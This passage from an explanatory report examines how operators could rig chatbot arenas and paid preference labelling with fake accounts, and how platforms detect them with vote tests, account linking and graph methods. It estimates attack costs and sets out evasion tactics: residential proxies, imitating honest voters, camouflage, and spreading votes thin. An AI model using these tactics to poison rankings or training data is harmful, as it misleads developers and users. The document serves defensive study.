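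### Public lists of authorised sellers

Much of 3ve's activity was selling ad space on counterfeit versions of well-known sites. A buyer can detect this by checking whether the seller is authorized to sell the space, without examining visitors.

The industry body IAB Tech Lab introduced *ads.txt* for this purpose in 2017. It is a plain text file that a publisher puts on its website. Each line lists an advertising exchange, a seller's account number there, and whether the publisher controls that account or has authorised a reseller. When someone offers ad space on a newspaper's site, the buyer's software can fetch the newspaper's file and reject the offer if the seller's account isn't in it. A fraudster would have to break into the newspaper's website to change the list.

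Exchanges publish a matching file, *sellers.json*, introduced in 2019. It can show which company is behind each account and whether that company sells its own ad space or someone else's. A buyer can often use both files to trace an offer from the exchange back to the publisher, although an exchange may keep some sellers' names confidential.

These lists verify the seller but don't show whether a site's visitors are real. Google and White Ops also saw signs that 3ve sold fake visitors to other publishers. A genuine newspaper that bought such visitors could still have had correct entries in both files. ICANNWiki cites a trade article titled *How Ads.txt Took Down 3ve*, but the takedown also required the FBI and private companies to redirect traffic from the scheme's domains.

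A developer that buys preference labels could similarly ask each vendor to list its subcontractors and mark every batch of labels with the ID of the subcontractor that produced it. This would expose batches from unknown sources and help the developer remove everything from a supplier that later proved dishonest. It would not show whether a listed supplier's fifty annotator accounts belong to fifty different people.

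### Access rules on arenas

Arenas try to stop some fake accounts before they vote. TTS Arena's *Voting* sets out the rules of a site where visitors compare computer-generated voices. Voters must sign in with an account at least 30 days old on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The voter's computer must also solve a small puzzle once per session, and another if the session begins to look risky.

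TTS Arena also scores each vote for risk, using its timing and signals from the device and network. It records high-risk votes but leaves them out of the public ranking, so an operator gets no obvious sign that the votes were excluded. Separately, the site searches for groups of accounts that favour one model and share an address or a device fingerprint (a combination of settings that can identify a computer). It then removes those accounts' past votes and recomputes the ranking.

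TTS Arena also counts only unchanged prompts from its own random selection towards the ranking, and only on their first use. This makes it harder for an operator to choose a prompt that reveals a model's identity. A text arena would lose more by adopting the rule, because its ranking is meant to reflect the questions people actually ask.

An account-age requirement delays operators but may not cost them much more, because they can register accounts in advance and wait a month, or buy old ones. Requiring a login can also change how honest people behave. Huang and colleagues warn that visitors may use an arena differently once they are no longer anonymous.

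*Proof-of-personhood* schemes aim to give each person exactly one credential, ideally without revealing who they are. World, formerly Worldcoin, photographs a person's irises and checks that nobody with the same pattern has enrolled before. The person can then prove to a website that they hold a credential without showing which one, and the website can still recognise a second attempt by the same holder. This approach comes closest to the certification that Douceur thought necessary, but people can still sell or lend their credentials.

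### What an operator would pay

Access rules can be compared by what they add to the price of an attack. Huang and colleagues give a formula for this:

total cost = ⌈N / m⌉ × price per account + N × price per action + fixed cost

N is the number of actions the attack needs, m is the number allowed per account, and the brackets mean rounding up. The fixed cost is $440 for software that recognises the target model's answers. Without defences, one account is enough and actions are almost free, so the attack costs about $440.

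Moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took 206,000 chats in the simulation. If the arena allows 100 chats per account, the operator needs 2,060 accounts. An operator promoting a newly released model might need fewer, because arenas tend to show new models more often.

Many platforms send a code by text message to confirm a new account, and vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell the use of phone numbers to receive these codes. Researchers at Cambridge track this part of the price of an account. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives average prices per code of $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan for the year to July 2025. The *Methodology* for the researchers' Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) includes OpenAI among the platforms for which vendors sell codes, so this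 market also covers accounts that could rate ChatGPT's answers.

At the US price, 2,060 codes cost $536. The table applies the formula to several possible rules. It assumes that actions cost nothing unless the arena requires a new prompt for each one.

| Rule | Accounts | Account cost | Action cost | Total, including $440 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 1 | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | About $440 |
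| 100 chats per account, UK numbers | 2,060 | $206 | Almost nothing | $646 |
| 100 chats per account, US numbers | 2,060 | $536 | Almost nothing | $976 |
| 100 chats per account, Japanese numbers | 2,060 | $10,156 | Almost nothing | $10,596 |
| 5 chats per account, US numbers | 41,200 | $10,712 | Almost nothing | $11,152 |
| 100 chats per account, US numbers, new prompt each time | 2,060 | $536 | $453,200 | About $454,000 |

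These totals are probably too low, because the operator also needs network addresses and somebody to run the operation, and codes often fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's codes worked only 21% of the time, although another's worked over 90% of the time. If the operator had to pay for failed codes at the worse rate, verifying 2,060 accounts would cost about $2,550. Even so, a phone check and a limit of 100 chats would barely deter a company that wants its model in first place.

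Phone checks still help somewhat by making accounts more expensive to buy. *Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts*, an older study of the black market, found that accounts with a verified phone number cost 10 to 100 times as much as those without. Prices also vary by country, and the Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and rules on photo ID. An arena could require numbers from countries where prices are high, but it would then turn away honest visitors from everywhere else.

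Stricter rate limits have a similar drawback. Huang and colleagues suggest basing the limit on honest users' activity, for instance by setting it at the median. A median limit would restrict up to half of those users, and the arenas' most active voters would reach it first.

The measure in the last row of the table is by far the most expensive for the operator. Huang and colleagues propose that arenas reject or give less weight to prompts that have been used before. The operator would then need a new prompt for every chat, and new software to recognise the model's answer to it. They estimate this would cost about $2.20 per prompt. But the rule does little against a developer promoting its own model, because the developer could recognise the model's answers by a hidden watermark or by checking them against its own logs.

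A CAPTCHA for every chat also raises the price per action by the fee that commercial services charge to solve it. At an assumed $2 per thousand, this would add $412 to the cost of the attack. A CAPTCHA only for votes would add about $6, because the operator votes in 3,127 of the 206,000 chats.

### What an AI company can see

Anthropic has published the most detailed descriptions of how an AI company links fake customer accounts. They concern *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation is often legitimate, but Anthropic bans competitors from using Claude for it and does not offer Claude commercially in China. The operators in these cases used the accounts to collect answers, and Anthropic did not accuse them of planting ratings. The cases are relevant here because an operator who wanted to plant ratings would need the same kind of account.

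Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic linked the accounts through network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. Other companies had seen some of the same actors. The accounts attributed to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. The Moonshot accounts were harder to link because they were of several types.

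The content of the requests also helped. A single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, stand out.

Later operators hid their accounts better. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, that used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned the pool, the traffic quickly moved to a second one. Anthropic now tries to attribute a whole cluster to an organisation before it acts, instead of banning accounts one by one. It can also require proof of identity from customers whose accounts show signs of abuse.

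Counting such accounts seems difficult, judging by the published numbers. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's lab had used 25,000 accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The September report gives a figure of over 151 million between May and July. Usage may have risen sharply in July, or the first count may have missed much of the activity.

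Anthropic does not report how many honest customers it flagged by mistake, and outsiders cannot check its attributions. The campaigns were also conspicuous. At its peak, the one attributed to Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from just over 3,500 accounts, or more than 800 per account. An operator who submits two ratings from each of fifty accounts would give Anthropic much less activity to analyze. A lab can evidently link heavy users who make some effort to hide, but nobody has published comparable evidence about occasional users.

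### Where linking fails

*Residential proxies* cause the most trouble for linking accounts by IP address. These services send a customer's traffic through home internet connections, sometimes without the household's knowledge. With enough of these connections, an operator can give every account its own address. Linking the accounts then depends on the operator making a mistake elsewhere, such as paying for several of them with one card.

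Shared networks cause the opposite error by making honest people look linked. Metwally and colleagues therefore ignored popular IP addresses, which protects honest people but also lets an operator avoid detection by using one. False links could be a serious problem in paid annotation, where a vendor may well have all its staff in one building, so a detector that flagged every shared address would flag the entire workforce.

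Even a correct link between accounts may not identify their operator. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's second pool had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies used the same reseller. In another case, a single account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. If one of them had been submitting dishonest ratings, banning the account would have removed the others' honest ratings too.

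Linking accounts is almost useless against an operator who hires real people. If the operator pays 2,000 people to vote from home, on their own devices and with accounts they have had for years, the accounts have no shared details to link them. Huang and colleagues consider it almost impossible to stop a wealthy operator who does this, and aim only to make the attack more expensive.

Many people who study AI training data have no network data. A public preference dataset typically contains prompts, answers and choices, perhaps with an anonymous number for each annotator. Publishing network addresses would expose the annotators, and privacy can limit the use of these addresses even inside companies. The Media Rating Council's *2024 IVT Interim Updates* (2024) list privacy among the areas where the advertising standard needed additions. A platform could compare the addresses itself and publish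 only a group number for accounts that appear linked. Otherwise, an outside researcher can look for a coordinated group only in the votes and the text.

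## Testing voters one at a time

The simplest way to look for an operator in voting data is to take each account separately and ask whether an ordinary user could plausibly have cast its votes. The platform needs a way to tell which votes came from the same account, a record of how ordinary users vote, and a rule for how far an account may depart from that record. It does not need payment details or device fingerprints.

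### Fisher's combined test

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this test. It treats each network address as one user and calculates a *p-value* for every vote. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing unusual is going on.

Suppose a user compares models A and B and votes for B. Ignoring ties, the p-value is

p = (earlier votes for B + 1) / (earlier votes on this pair + 1)

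If B won 99 of 999 earlier comparisons, p is 100 / 1,000, or 0.1. One such vote means little, since about one honest voter in ten prefers B. To judge a series of votes, the researchers combine the p-values with a formula named after the statistician Ronald Fisher:

M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pⱼ)

Here j is the number of votes the user has cast so far. A vote with a p-value of 0.5 adds 1.39 to M, and one with a p-value of 0.1 adds 4.61. If an honest user's p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, each vote would add 2 on average. M would then follow the chi-squared distribution, which gives the chance that an honest user reaches any given total.

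The platform checks M at five random points in the user's first 100 votes, so users can't plan around the checks. Each check could raise a false alarm, so the platform divides α, the overall false alarm rate it accepts, equally among the five. With α at 10%, the threshold after ten votes is about 35. Ten votes for models that usually win 10% of the time bring M to 46, so a check at that point would flag the user. *SciArena* (2025) uses the same test in an arena for scientific questions.

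The test has trouble detecting an operator who promotes a decent model. Votes for a model that usually wins half the time add 1.39 each to M, less than the expected 2, so M never reaches the threshold however many the operator casts. Repeating a vote raises suspicion only if fewer than about 37% of earlier voters made the same choice. The published formula also detects unusual votes for only one model in each pair. A vote for whichever model comes first in the database always has a p-value of 1 and adds nothing, so a platform would have to run the test in both directions to catch every unusual vote.

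Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 50 users. They hand-picked 25 anomalous users whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as sending "hi" 100 times. The other 25 were normal users with at least 50 votes each. According to the conference version of *Chatbot Arena*, the test flagged 13 anomalous users and 1 normal user with α at 10%. With α at 30%, it flagged 21 anomalous users and 8 normal ones.

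At the stricter setting, the test caught 52% of the anomalous users, and 13 of the 14 users it flagged (93%) were anomalous. The paper describes these results as a true positive rate of 90%, which is misleading because that term normally means the share of anomalous users that a test catches. The researchers found that the users it missed behaved abnormally only some of the time. An operator would presumably do the same on purpose to avoid detection, which someone who types "hi" 100 times isn't trying to do.

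The checks also miss most accounts that cast only a few votes. If the five checks fall at random within the first 100 votes, an account that stops after six votes has about a 73% chance of never facing one. Most accounts probably stop this early, since the 1.67 million votes in Huang and colleagues' simulation came from 477,322 users, an average of 3.5 votes each.

### The likelihood test

Huang and colleagues proposed a different test as a defence against their own simulated attack. The platform first estimates from past votes how likely an honest user's vote is to go to each model. It then multiplies these probabilities together for all the votes that an account has cast. The product, L, is the likelihood that an honest user would produce this series of votes, and the test statistic is

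T = −2 ln L

A high T means the account made choices that honest users rarely make. To judge whether T is too high, the platform simulates many honest accounts with the same number of votes and calculates T for each. The p-value is the share of simulated accounts whose T is at least as high as the real account's. Huang and colleagues flag the account if the p-value is below 0.01.

Suppose an arena has four models, which receive 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of honest votes. If an account votes six times for the least popular model, L is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and T is 27.6. Only about one simulated account in a million would have a T that high, so the platform flags the account.

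If another account votes six times for the most popular model, L is 0.4⁶, or 0.0041, and T is 11.0. No series of six votes has a lower T, so every simulated account has a T at least as high and the p-value is 1. The platform clears the account, although only 0.4% of honest users would vote for that model six times in a row. Although the test is sensitive to strange choices, it is not sensitive to suspicious consistency, so it offers little protection against an operator who promotes an already popular model.

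In the experiments, the test could identify an operator who voted at random in comparisons that didn't include the target. An operator who followed the public ranking in those comparisons easily escaped detection.

### Publishing slightly wrong scores

Huang and colleagues' second design uses the public ranking to catch operators who copy it. The platform adds random noise to the models' Bradley-Terry scores before publishing them and keeps the true scores secret. Honest users vote on the answers in front of them, so their votes still follow the true scores on average, while an operator who copies the ranking will follow the altered scores.

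The platform now has a specific alternative to test against, so it can use a *likelihood ratio*:

Λ = probability of the votes if the account copies the published scores / probability of the votes if the account is honest

The Neyman-Pearson lemma shows that no other test catches more attackers at the same false alarm rate if the platform knows both probabilities.

Suppose honest users prefer model X to model Y 55% of the time, but the noisy scores imply that Y wins 60% of the time. Each vote for Y multiplies the ratio by 0.60 / 0.45, or 1.33, and each vote for X multiplies it by 0.40 / 0.55, or 0.73. An account that votes for Y 60% of the time needs about 100 votes on this pair to reach a ratio of 100. An honest account has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching that ratio. If the scores had larger errors, an imitator would reach it in fewer votes.

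But larger errors also make the leaderboard less accurate. Huang and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy as the average number of places by which the noise moved a model. More noise made imitators easier to detect but moved the models further. Models with nearly equal scores are the most likely to swap places, and developers care a great deal about small differences at the top of the leaderboard.

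An operator could also imitate honest users by having a chatbot judge the answers in comparisons that don't include the target, or by calculating the true scores from votes that the arena has released for research. If the platform gave each account different noise, an operator with 100 accounts could average the scores they see and remove about 90% of the noise. The trap therefore works best against an operator who doesn't know about it, and a platform that announces its methods loses much of that advantage.

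### Defences against simulated vote rigging

Min and colleagues tested three defences against the attacks they had simulated. The first suspends accounts that keep making the same choice. An operator who votes for the target and otherwise abstains produces long runs of abstentions, because the target rarely appears. In the simulation, once an account had made the same choice 100 times in a row, the platform discarded its next 200 votes. This removed about 80% of the attack's gain in rank.

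A repetition rule is easy to run and would probably stop crude programs. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) describes one such program, which sent 100 prompts to the live Chatbot Arena and got past its bot checks. It voted only for ties to avoid distorting the ranking. But an attacker could evade the rule by voting at random whenever the target is absent, or by abandoning each account before its hundredth chat.

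Min and colleagues then tried Huang and colleagues' likelihood test. It detected both random voting and the strategy of voting in nearly every comparison. But when an operator using the second strategy made about 20% of the votes imitate those of normal users, detection accuracy dropped to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its gain in rank. A variant of this strategy that relied only on public scores was hard to detect even without the imitation.

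Because an operator can spread votes over many accounts, the third defence filters individual votes, regardless of which account cast them. The platform uses past scores to predict each comparison and discards the vote if the loser's predicted chance of winning was above a set limit. With the limit at 90%, the two strategies that vote in nearly every comparison still raised the target by 10 and 9 places. With the limit at 70%, they raised it by 6 and 7 places.

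The filter also distorts honest results. If model A beats model B 75% of the time, a limit of 70% discards every vote for B, including those from the 25% of honest users who preferred it. A then wins every remaining vote. If a new model's early score is too low, the filter will also reject many of the later votes that could correct it. Because upsets affect scores so heavily, deleting them could change which model leads even when nobody is cheating.

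### Unusual but sincere voters

All these tests measure whether an account is ordinary, not whether its owner is honest. Someone who dislikes long answers may vote against a popular but wordy model every time. From a handful of votes, a platform can't tell this person from an operator who wants that model to lose.

Zhao and colleagues studied how much sincere people disagree. They gave four computer science students unlimited time to rate answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students rated qualities such as reasoning and writing style, which should be easier to agree on than a single overall preference. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The highest of the 20 results was 0.27, and 15 were below 0.1.

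Chiang and colleagues' figures look more reassuring. Ordinary users and experts chose the same answer 73% to 83% of the time when comparing GPT-4 Turbo with two weaker models. Some of that agreement must be due to chance, though, because both groups preferred GPT-4 Turbo in most comparisons. Zhao and colleagues also warn that operators can hide by asking open-ended questions, where any vote looks reasonable.

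They suggest comparing users' overall rankings of the models, because people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better. That could help identify careless voters, but a user with three or four votes has no meaningful ranking of a hundred models.

An account with dozens of votes provides more evidence, especially if the platform has kept the answers it voted on. A person who likes short answers should prefer them from any model, whereas an operator favours one model whether its answers are short or long. When that model gets something plainly wrong, a person who sincerely prefers it should still vote against it sometimes. A patient operator could do the same, though this would slightly weaken the attack.

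The definition of an ordinary user is uncertain. In Chiang and colleagues' data, 77% of conversations were in English, 5% were in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%, so a Japanese speaker who prefers whichever model writes the best Japanese may look odd against the mostly English record. Tastes also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports, based on Chatbot Arena votes, that people's standards for language models are rising. If so, old votes may be a poor guide to how honest users vote now, particularly how often they vote that both answers are bad.

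A platform that discards unusual voters will produce a ranking that reflects majority taste more than its users' actual views. Zhao and colleagues argue that votes based on personal taste carry useful information and shouldn't count as noise.

### How many votes it takes to flag an account

A plain count avoids some of the weaknesses of the two published tests. It would easily catch an account that votes only when the target appears, because an honest user who casts six votes would almost never see the same model in all six comparisons. To avoid being caught this way, the operator might vote sensibly in other comparisons, so that only the votes on the target are biased.

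If honest users choose the target in half of the comparisons that include it, the chance that an honest account votes for it seven times out of seven is 1/2⁷, or 0.0078. That is below the usual threshold of 0.01, so the platform can flag the account. The chance of six out of six is 0.016, which is above the threshold.

The threshold of 0.01 is suitable for testing one account, but an arena tests all of them. If 100,000 honest accounts had each voted on the target seven times, about 780 would have chosen it every time by luck. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at or below 1%, the platform can divide the threshold by the number of accounts, which is called a Bonferroni correction. The new threshold is 0.01 / 100,000, or one in 10 million, and an account reaches it only after 24 straight votes for the target. Huang and colleagues' simulated p-values would also take a lot of computation,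 since the platform would need well over 10 million simulated accounts to measure such a small probability.

With six votes on the target from each account, 522 accounts could supply the 3,127 votes that took the fifth-ranked model to first place in Huang and colleagues' simulation. None of them would be flagged, even at the uncorrected threshold. After the correction, each account could safely cast 23 such votes, so 136 accounts would be enough. The better the target already is, the fewer accounts the operator needs:

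| How often honest users choose the target | Straight votes that trigger a flag, one account tested | Accounts needed to avoid it | Straight votes that trigger a flag, 100,000 accounts tested | Accounts needed to avoid it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 4 | 1,043 | 14 | 241 |
| 50% | 7 | 522 | 24 | 136 |
| 70% | 13 | 261 | 46 | 70 |
| 90% | 44 | 73 | 153 | 21 |

The operator would have to work harder than the table suggests, because the arena chooses the pairs. To complete the 206,000 chats, each of 522 accounts would need about 395, far above normal activity. At 100 chats per account, each account would vote on the target only once or twice, so a test of individual voters would have almost no relevant data.

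Paid annotation is more promising because each person contributes so much. Chiang and colleagues list a preference dataset from Anthropic with 338,704 conversations from 143 people, or about 2,400 each. If an annotator judged 400 comparisons involving a brand and chose it 240 times where honest colleagues would choose it 200 times, the excess would be four standard deviations and very unlikely to be luck. It is hard to know how honest colleagues would have chosen, because the answers are usually new and few people judge the same pair. A developer could pay for second opinions or use the reward model's predictions, but a reward model trained on the suspect labels may have learned the same bias.

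### Pooling votes

Votes that look normal in each account can be overwhelming evidence of manipulation when pooled. Suppose 522 accounts each vote on the target six times and choose it 60% of the time, while honest users choose it 50% of the time. A typical account would choose it three or four times out of six, which no test could distinguish from chance. Together, the accounts would cast 3,132 votes and choose the target about 1,879 times, which is 11 standard deviations above the 1,566 expected from honest users.

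The platform can only do this calculation if it knows which accounts to pool, and it can't choose them by the votes it wants to test. If 100,000 honest accounts had each voted on the target six times, about 1,560 would have chosen it every time by luck. Suppose an operator adds 522 accounts that also choose it every time, bringing the total to about 2,080. The platform could conclude from the surplus that something was wrong, but if it banned all 2,080 accounts, about three-quarters of them would be honest. The surplus isn't proof of an attack either, because a few hundred sincere admirers of the model would produce the same numbers.

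The platform therefore has to group accounts by other evidence, such as when they signed up, when they vote or what they ask, and only then test whether the group's votes are biased. Chatbot Arena already looks for patterns in users' prompts that may indicate a coordinated campaign, according to *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025). Sincere voters with unusual taste are also less likely to be wrongly flagged under this approach, because an odd voting record would matter only if the account also belonged to a suspicious group.

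## Review spam methods for finding coordinated groups

Review sites and social networks also have to work out which accounts belong together before they can judge what those accounts did. If a shop buys fifty five-star reviews, each account that posts one may look like an ordinary customer's, so a moderator who reads the reviews one at a time may find nothing wrong. The accounts become suspicious only when someone notices that they keep reviewing the same things.

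Researchers usually look for such accounts by drawing a network that links each account to every target (product, page or software project) it has reviewed, liked or followed. Honest people's links are scattered, except for the many that lead to popular targets. A seller of fake reviews has a limited supply of accounts and reuses them for many clients. This creates a dense block, meaning a set of accounts linked to most of the same small set of targets.

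### Scoring groups of reviewers

Mukherjee, Liu and Glance (2012), in *Spotting Fake Reviewer Groups in Consumer Reviews*, looked for these blocks in 109,518 Amazon reviews by 53,469 people. They listed every set of two or more reviewers who had all reviewed the same three or more products, and found 7,052. Many were probably coincidences, since plenty of people review an iPod, an iPhone and an iPad.

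They then scored each group on several signs of coordination. One is how quickly its members reviewed a product:

time score = 1 − (days between the group's first and last review) / τ

The score is 0 if the gap is longer than τ, a limit that the researchers estimate separately. Another sign is how far the group's ratings differ from everyone else's:

rating deviation = |group's average rating − other reviewers' average rating| / 4

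One group gave five stars to the same three products within four days. If τ were 30 days, its time score would be 1 − 4/30, or 0.87. If other customers gave an average of three stars, its rating deviation would be 0.5, which is the two-star difference divided by 4, the largest difference possible on a five-star scale. The method keeps a group's highest score on any product, so quiet behaviour on other products can't hide one suspicious burst. It also compares the wording of the reviews and treats a group as more suspicious if it shares members with other suspicious groups.

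Eight people who worked for online shopping companies judged 2,431 of the groups. Their agreement was 0.79, where 1 is perfect, even though people can rarely recognise a fake review by reading it alone. Each member of the group in the example looked genuine individually. Some of the agreement may come from the list of warning signs the judges received beforehand, which included reviews posted close together. Still, a developer with a list of suspicious accounts would probably get better judgements from people who see a whole group at once.

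### Lockstep behaviour on Facebook

*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a method that Facebook used to find fake likes. It uses only records of who liked which page and when. A group is suspicious if it has at least n accounts and m pages, and each account liked at least a set share of those pages at about the same time as the others. Each page has its own time window, so the method still connects the two bursts of likes if an operator promotes one page in January and the next in July.

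Finding every such group exactly would take too long on a network of a billion people. CopyCatch instead starts from a randomly chosen like and collects the accounts that liked the same page at around that time. It then alternates between adjusting the time windows to include more accounts and looking for other pages those accounts have in common. Facebook repeated this from thousands of starting points.

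The rule limits even an operator who knows about it. Suppose someone with N accounts wants to promote M pages and gives each page as many likes as possible without creating a suspicious group. The number of likes they can add at once is

(m − 1)N + (n − 1)M − (n − 1)(m − 1)

An illustrative rule might flag any 20 accounts that like the same 5 pages within a week. Under this rule, an operator with 1,000 accounts and 100 pages can add 5,824 likes at once, out of a possible 100,000, without being flagged. After that, most pages can gain only about three likes a day. These figures assume one simple strategy, and finding the best one was an unsolved mathematical problem at the time. The rule also misses an operator who promotes only four pages, even if all 1,000 accounts like each one.

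Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, developed a more flexible method called SynchroTrap, which can also handle actions that people repeat. Two actions by different accounts match if they involve the same object and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. The object can be a page or an app, but it can also be the network address that both accounts used. SynchroTrap then measures overlap with the Jaccard coefficient, as Metwally and colleagues did for website visitors:

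similarity = matched actions / (actions by A + actions by B − matched actions)

If account A acted 10 times, account B acted 8 times and 6 of their actions match, the similarity is 6 / 12, or 0.5. SynchroTrap connects every pair above a threshold and treats each connected set of accounts as one cluster. Two dissimilar accounts can therefore be in the same cluster if a chain of similar accounts connects them.

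In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram, involving more than 2 million accounts. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples and confirmed that at least 99% of the accounts in each were malicious. The company's other defences had missed about 1.9 million of the accounts. Precision was high partly because Facebook ignored clusters below a threshold of 200 accounts. Above that threshold, nearly every account was malicious. Nobody measured how many smaller groups the method missed.

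Many of these accounts belonged to real people. Among the inspected accounts that had installed dishonest apps, malware had hijacked 43% and tricks such as phishing another 21%, while only 29% were fake. Beutel's team investigated 22 of CopyCatch's groups and found that all were fraudulent, but 13 came from malicious browser extensions and only 5 from fake accounts. An identity check at sign-up would not have stopped the hijacked accounts, but both methods could catch them because they examine what accounts do together.

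Cao and colleagues also prove a limit on how many accounts can act on one object in a given period without detection, but the limit is too high to matter. With one-hour matching windows and a week of data, their formula allows about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts. In practice, SynchroTrap relies on operators being in a hurry. They have reason to hurry because customers often pay for a certain number of likes by a certain date, and rented computers are billed by the hour.

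### Dense blocks and camouflage

An operator can make accounts look more normal by having them also review popular products, which is called *camouflage*. FRAUDAR, which Hooi, Shin and colleagues (2017) describe in *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage*, is designed to resist this. It searches for the set of accounts and targets with the highest score:

score = total weight of the links inside the set / number of accounts and targets in the set

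The weight of a link depends on how many links its target has in the whole network, d:

weight = 1 / ln(d + 5)

A link to a product with 3 reviews has a weight of 0.48, while a link to one with 1,000 reviews has a weight of 0.14. Without this discount, the densest part of the network would usually consist of bestsellers and their many honest customers.

FRAUDAR starts with the whole network. At each step it removes the account or target whose links have the least total weight, and recalculates the score. When nothing remains, it returns the set that had the highest score along the way. That set's score is at least half the highest possible score.

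Suppose there are six accounts. A, B and C have each reviewed three little-known products, P, Q and R. As camouflage, A has also reviewed S, and B has also reviewed T. The other three accounts are honest. D has reviewed S and T, while E and F have reviewed only S. Each link to P, Q or R (3 reviews each) has a weight of 0.481, each link to S (4 reviews) has a weight of 0.455, and each link to T (2 reviews) has a weight of 0.514.

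| Removed | Weight lost | Weight left | Accounts and products left | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | – | 7.18 | 11 | 0.652 |
| E | 0.46 | 6.72 | 10 | 0.672 |
| F | 0.46 | 6.27 | 9 | 0.696 |
| S | 0.91 | 5.36 | 8 | 0.670 |
| D | 0.51 | 4.84 | 7 | 0.692 |
| T | 0.51 | 4.33 | 6 | **0.721** |
| C | 1.44 | 2.89 | 5 | 0.577 |

The score is highest when only A, B, C, P, Q and R remain, and every later removal lowers it. FRAUDAR therefore returns exactly the three dishonest accounts and the products they promoted.

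The camouflage didn't help A and B because a link's weight depends on the product's popularity, not the account's activity. A's links to P, Q and R keep the same weight however many other products A reviews. If all three dishonest accounts had reviewed S, FRAUDAR would have wrongly returned that honest product too. But FRAUDAR would have left S out if it had 1,000 reviews, because the three links would add only 0.43 to the group's total weight, too little to justify including another product.

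Hooi and colleagues ran FRAUDAR on a 2009 Twitter network with 1.47 billion links. It found about 4,000 accounts that followed 68% of the accounts in another group of similar size. Most of the detected accounts had tweeted content showing that they used follower-buying services.

An operator can still avoid detection by having each account serve only a few clients, which makes the block less dense because two accounts will rarely share the same clients. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) shows that FRAUDAR is vulnerable to this. It cites a campaign on the Chinese network Weibo in which 3 million fake accounts followed 20 customers, yet the group's density was close to that of honest users.

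### Bought reviews and bought stars

It is hard to tell how well such methods work on real fraud, because platforms rarely learn which reviews were bought. Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and colleagues got around this in *Detecting Fake-Review Buyers Using Network Structure* (2022) by observing which Amazon sellers bought reviews. These sellers' products were highly clustered in the network of products and reviewers. Network features predicted well which products had bought reviews, and clustering could identify those products even without labeled examples. Sellers can easily have a review reworded, but it is harder for them to avoid sharing reviewers with others who buy reviews in the same marketplace.

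The largest recent test was on GitHub, where programmers publish code in repositories and *star* the ones they like. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024; a different He) searched 326 million stars given from July 2019 to December 2024. It used CopyCatch to find groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories in which each repository had received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. It also looked for accounts that had starred one repository and then done almost nothing else.

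The search produced 6 million suspected fake stars, but fake accounts also star popular repositories as camouflage. The researchers therefore kept a repository only if it got more than 50 suspected stars in a single month and these made up over half of its stars that month. Suspected stars also had to make up more than 10% of its all-time total. This left 18,617 repositories and about 301,000 accounts. At the peak, in July 2024, suspected campaigns involved about one in six repositories that received at least 50 stars that month.

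When He and colleagues tested the method on a known malware campaign, it found 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts. Nobody could check directly how many of the suspected stars were genuine, so the researchers compared deletion rates. About 90% of the flagged repositories had since disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 4%. This supports the method for repositories but is weaker evidence for accounts, because a deleted account may have broken some other rule and a flagged account that remains may be honest. The researchers say the pattern alone doesn't justify punishing anyone and that GitHub would need private evidence such as network addresses.

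Most of the repositories seem to have spread malware, but among those still online, AI projects were the largest legitimate category. Fake stars did little to attract real ones. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month, about a fifth of the effect of a 1% increase in real stars. After two months, it was associated with slightly fewer real stars.

Stars could influence AI training if developers use them to choose code, as some open projects have done. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University trained PolyCoder, a model released in 2022, on repositories with at least 50 stars. Merchants usually sell stars in batches of 50 or 100, so a single batch could have taken a repository past that filter. Stars may not be a good filter anyway, since the BigCode project found in *SantaCoder* (2023) that training only on repositories with five or more stars made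 a model worse at programming. It is unclear whether the leading AI companies use stars today.

### Small groups of conference reviewers

The results from Facebook, Twitter and GitHub mostly involved large groups. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the same approach works on small ones. At computer science conferences, authors often review each other's submissions, and reviewers first *bid* on the papers they want to review. Members of a *collusion ring* bid on each other's papers, hoping to be assigned to them and recommend accepting them.

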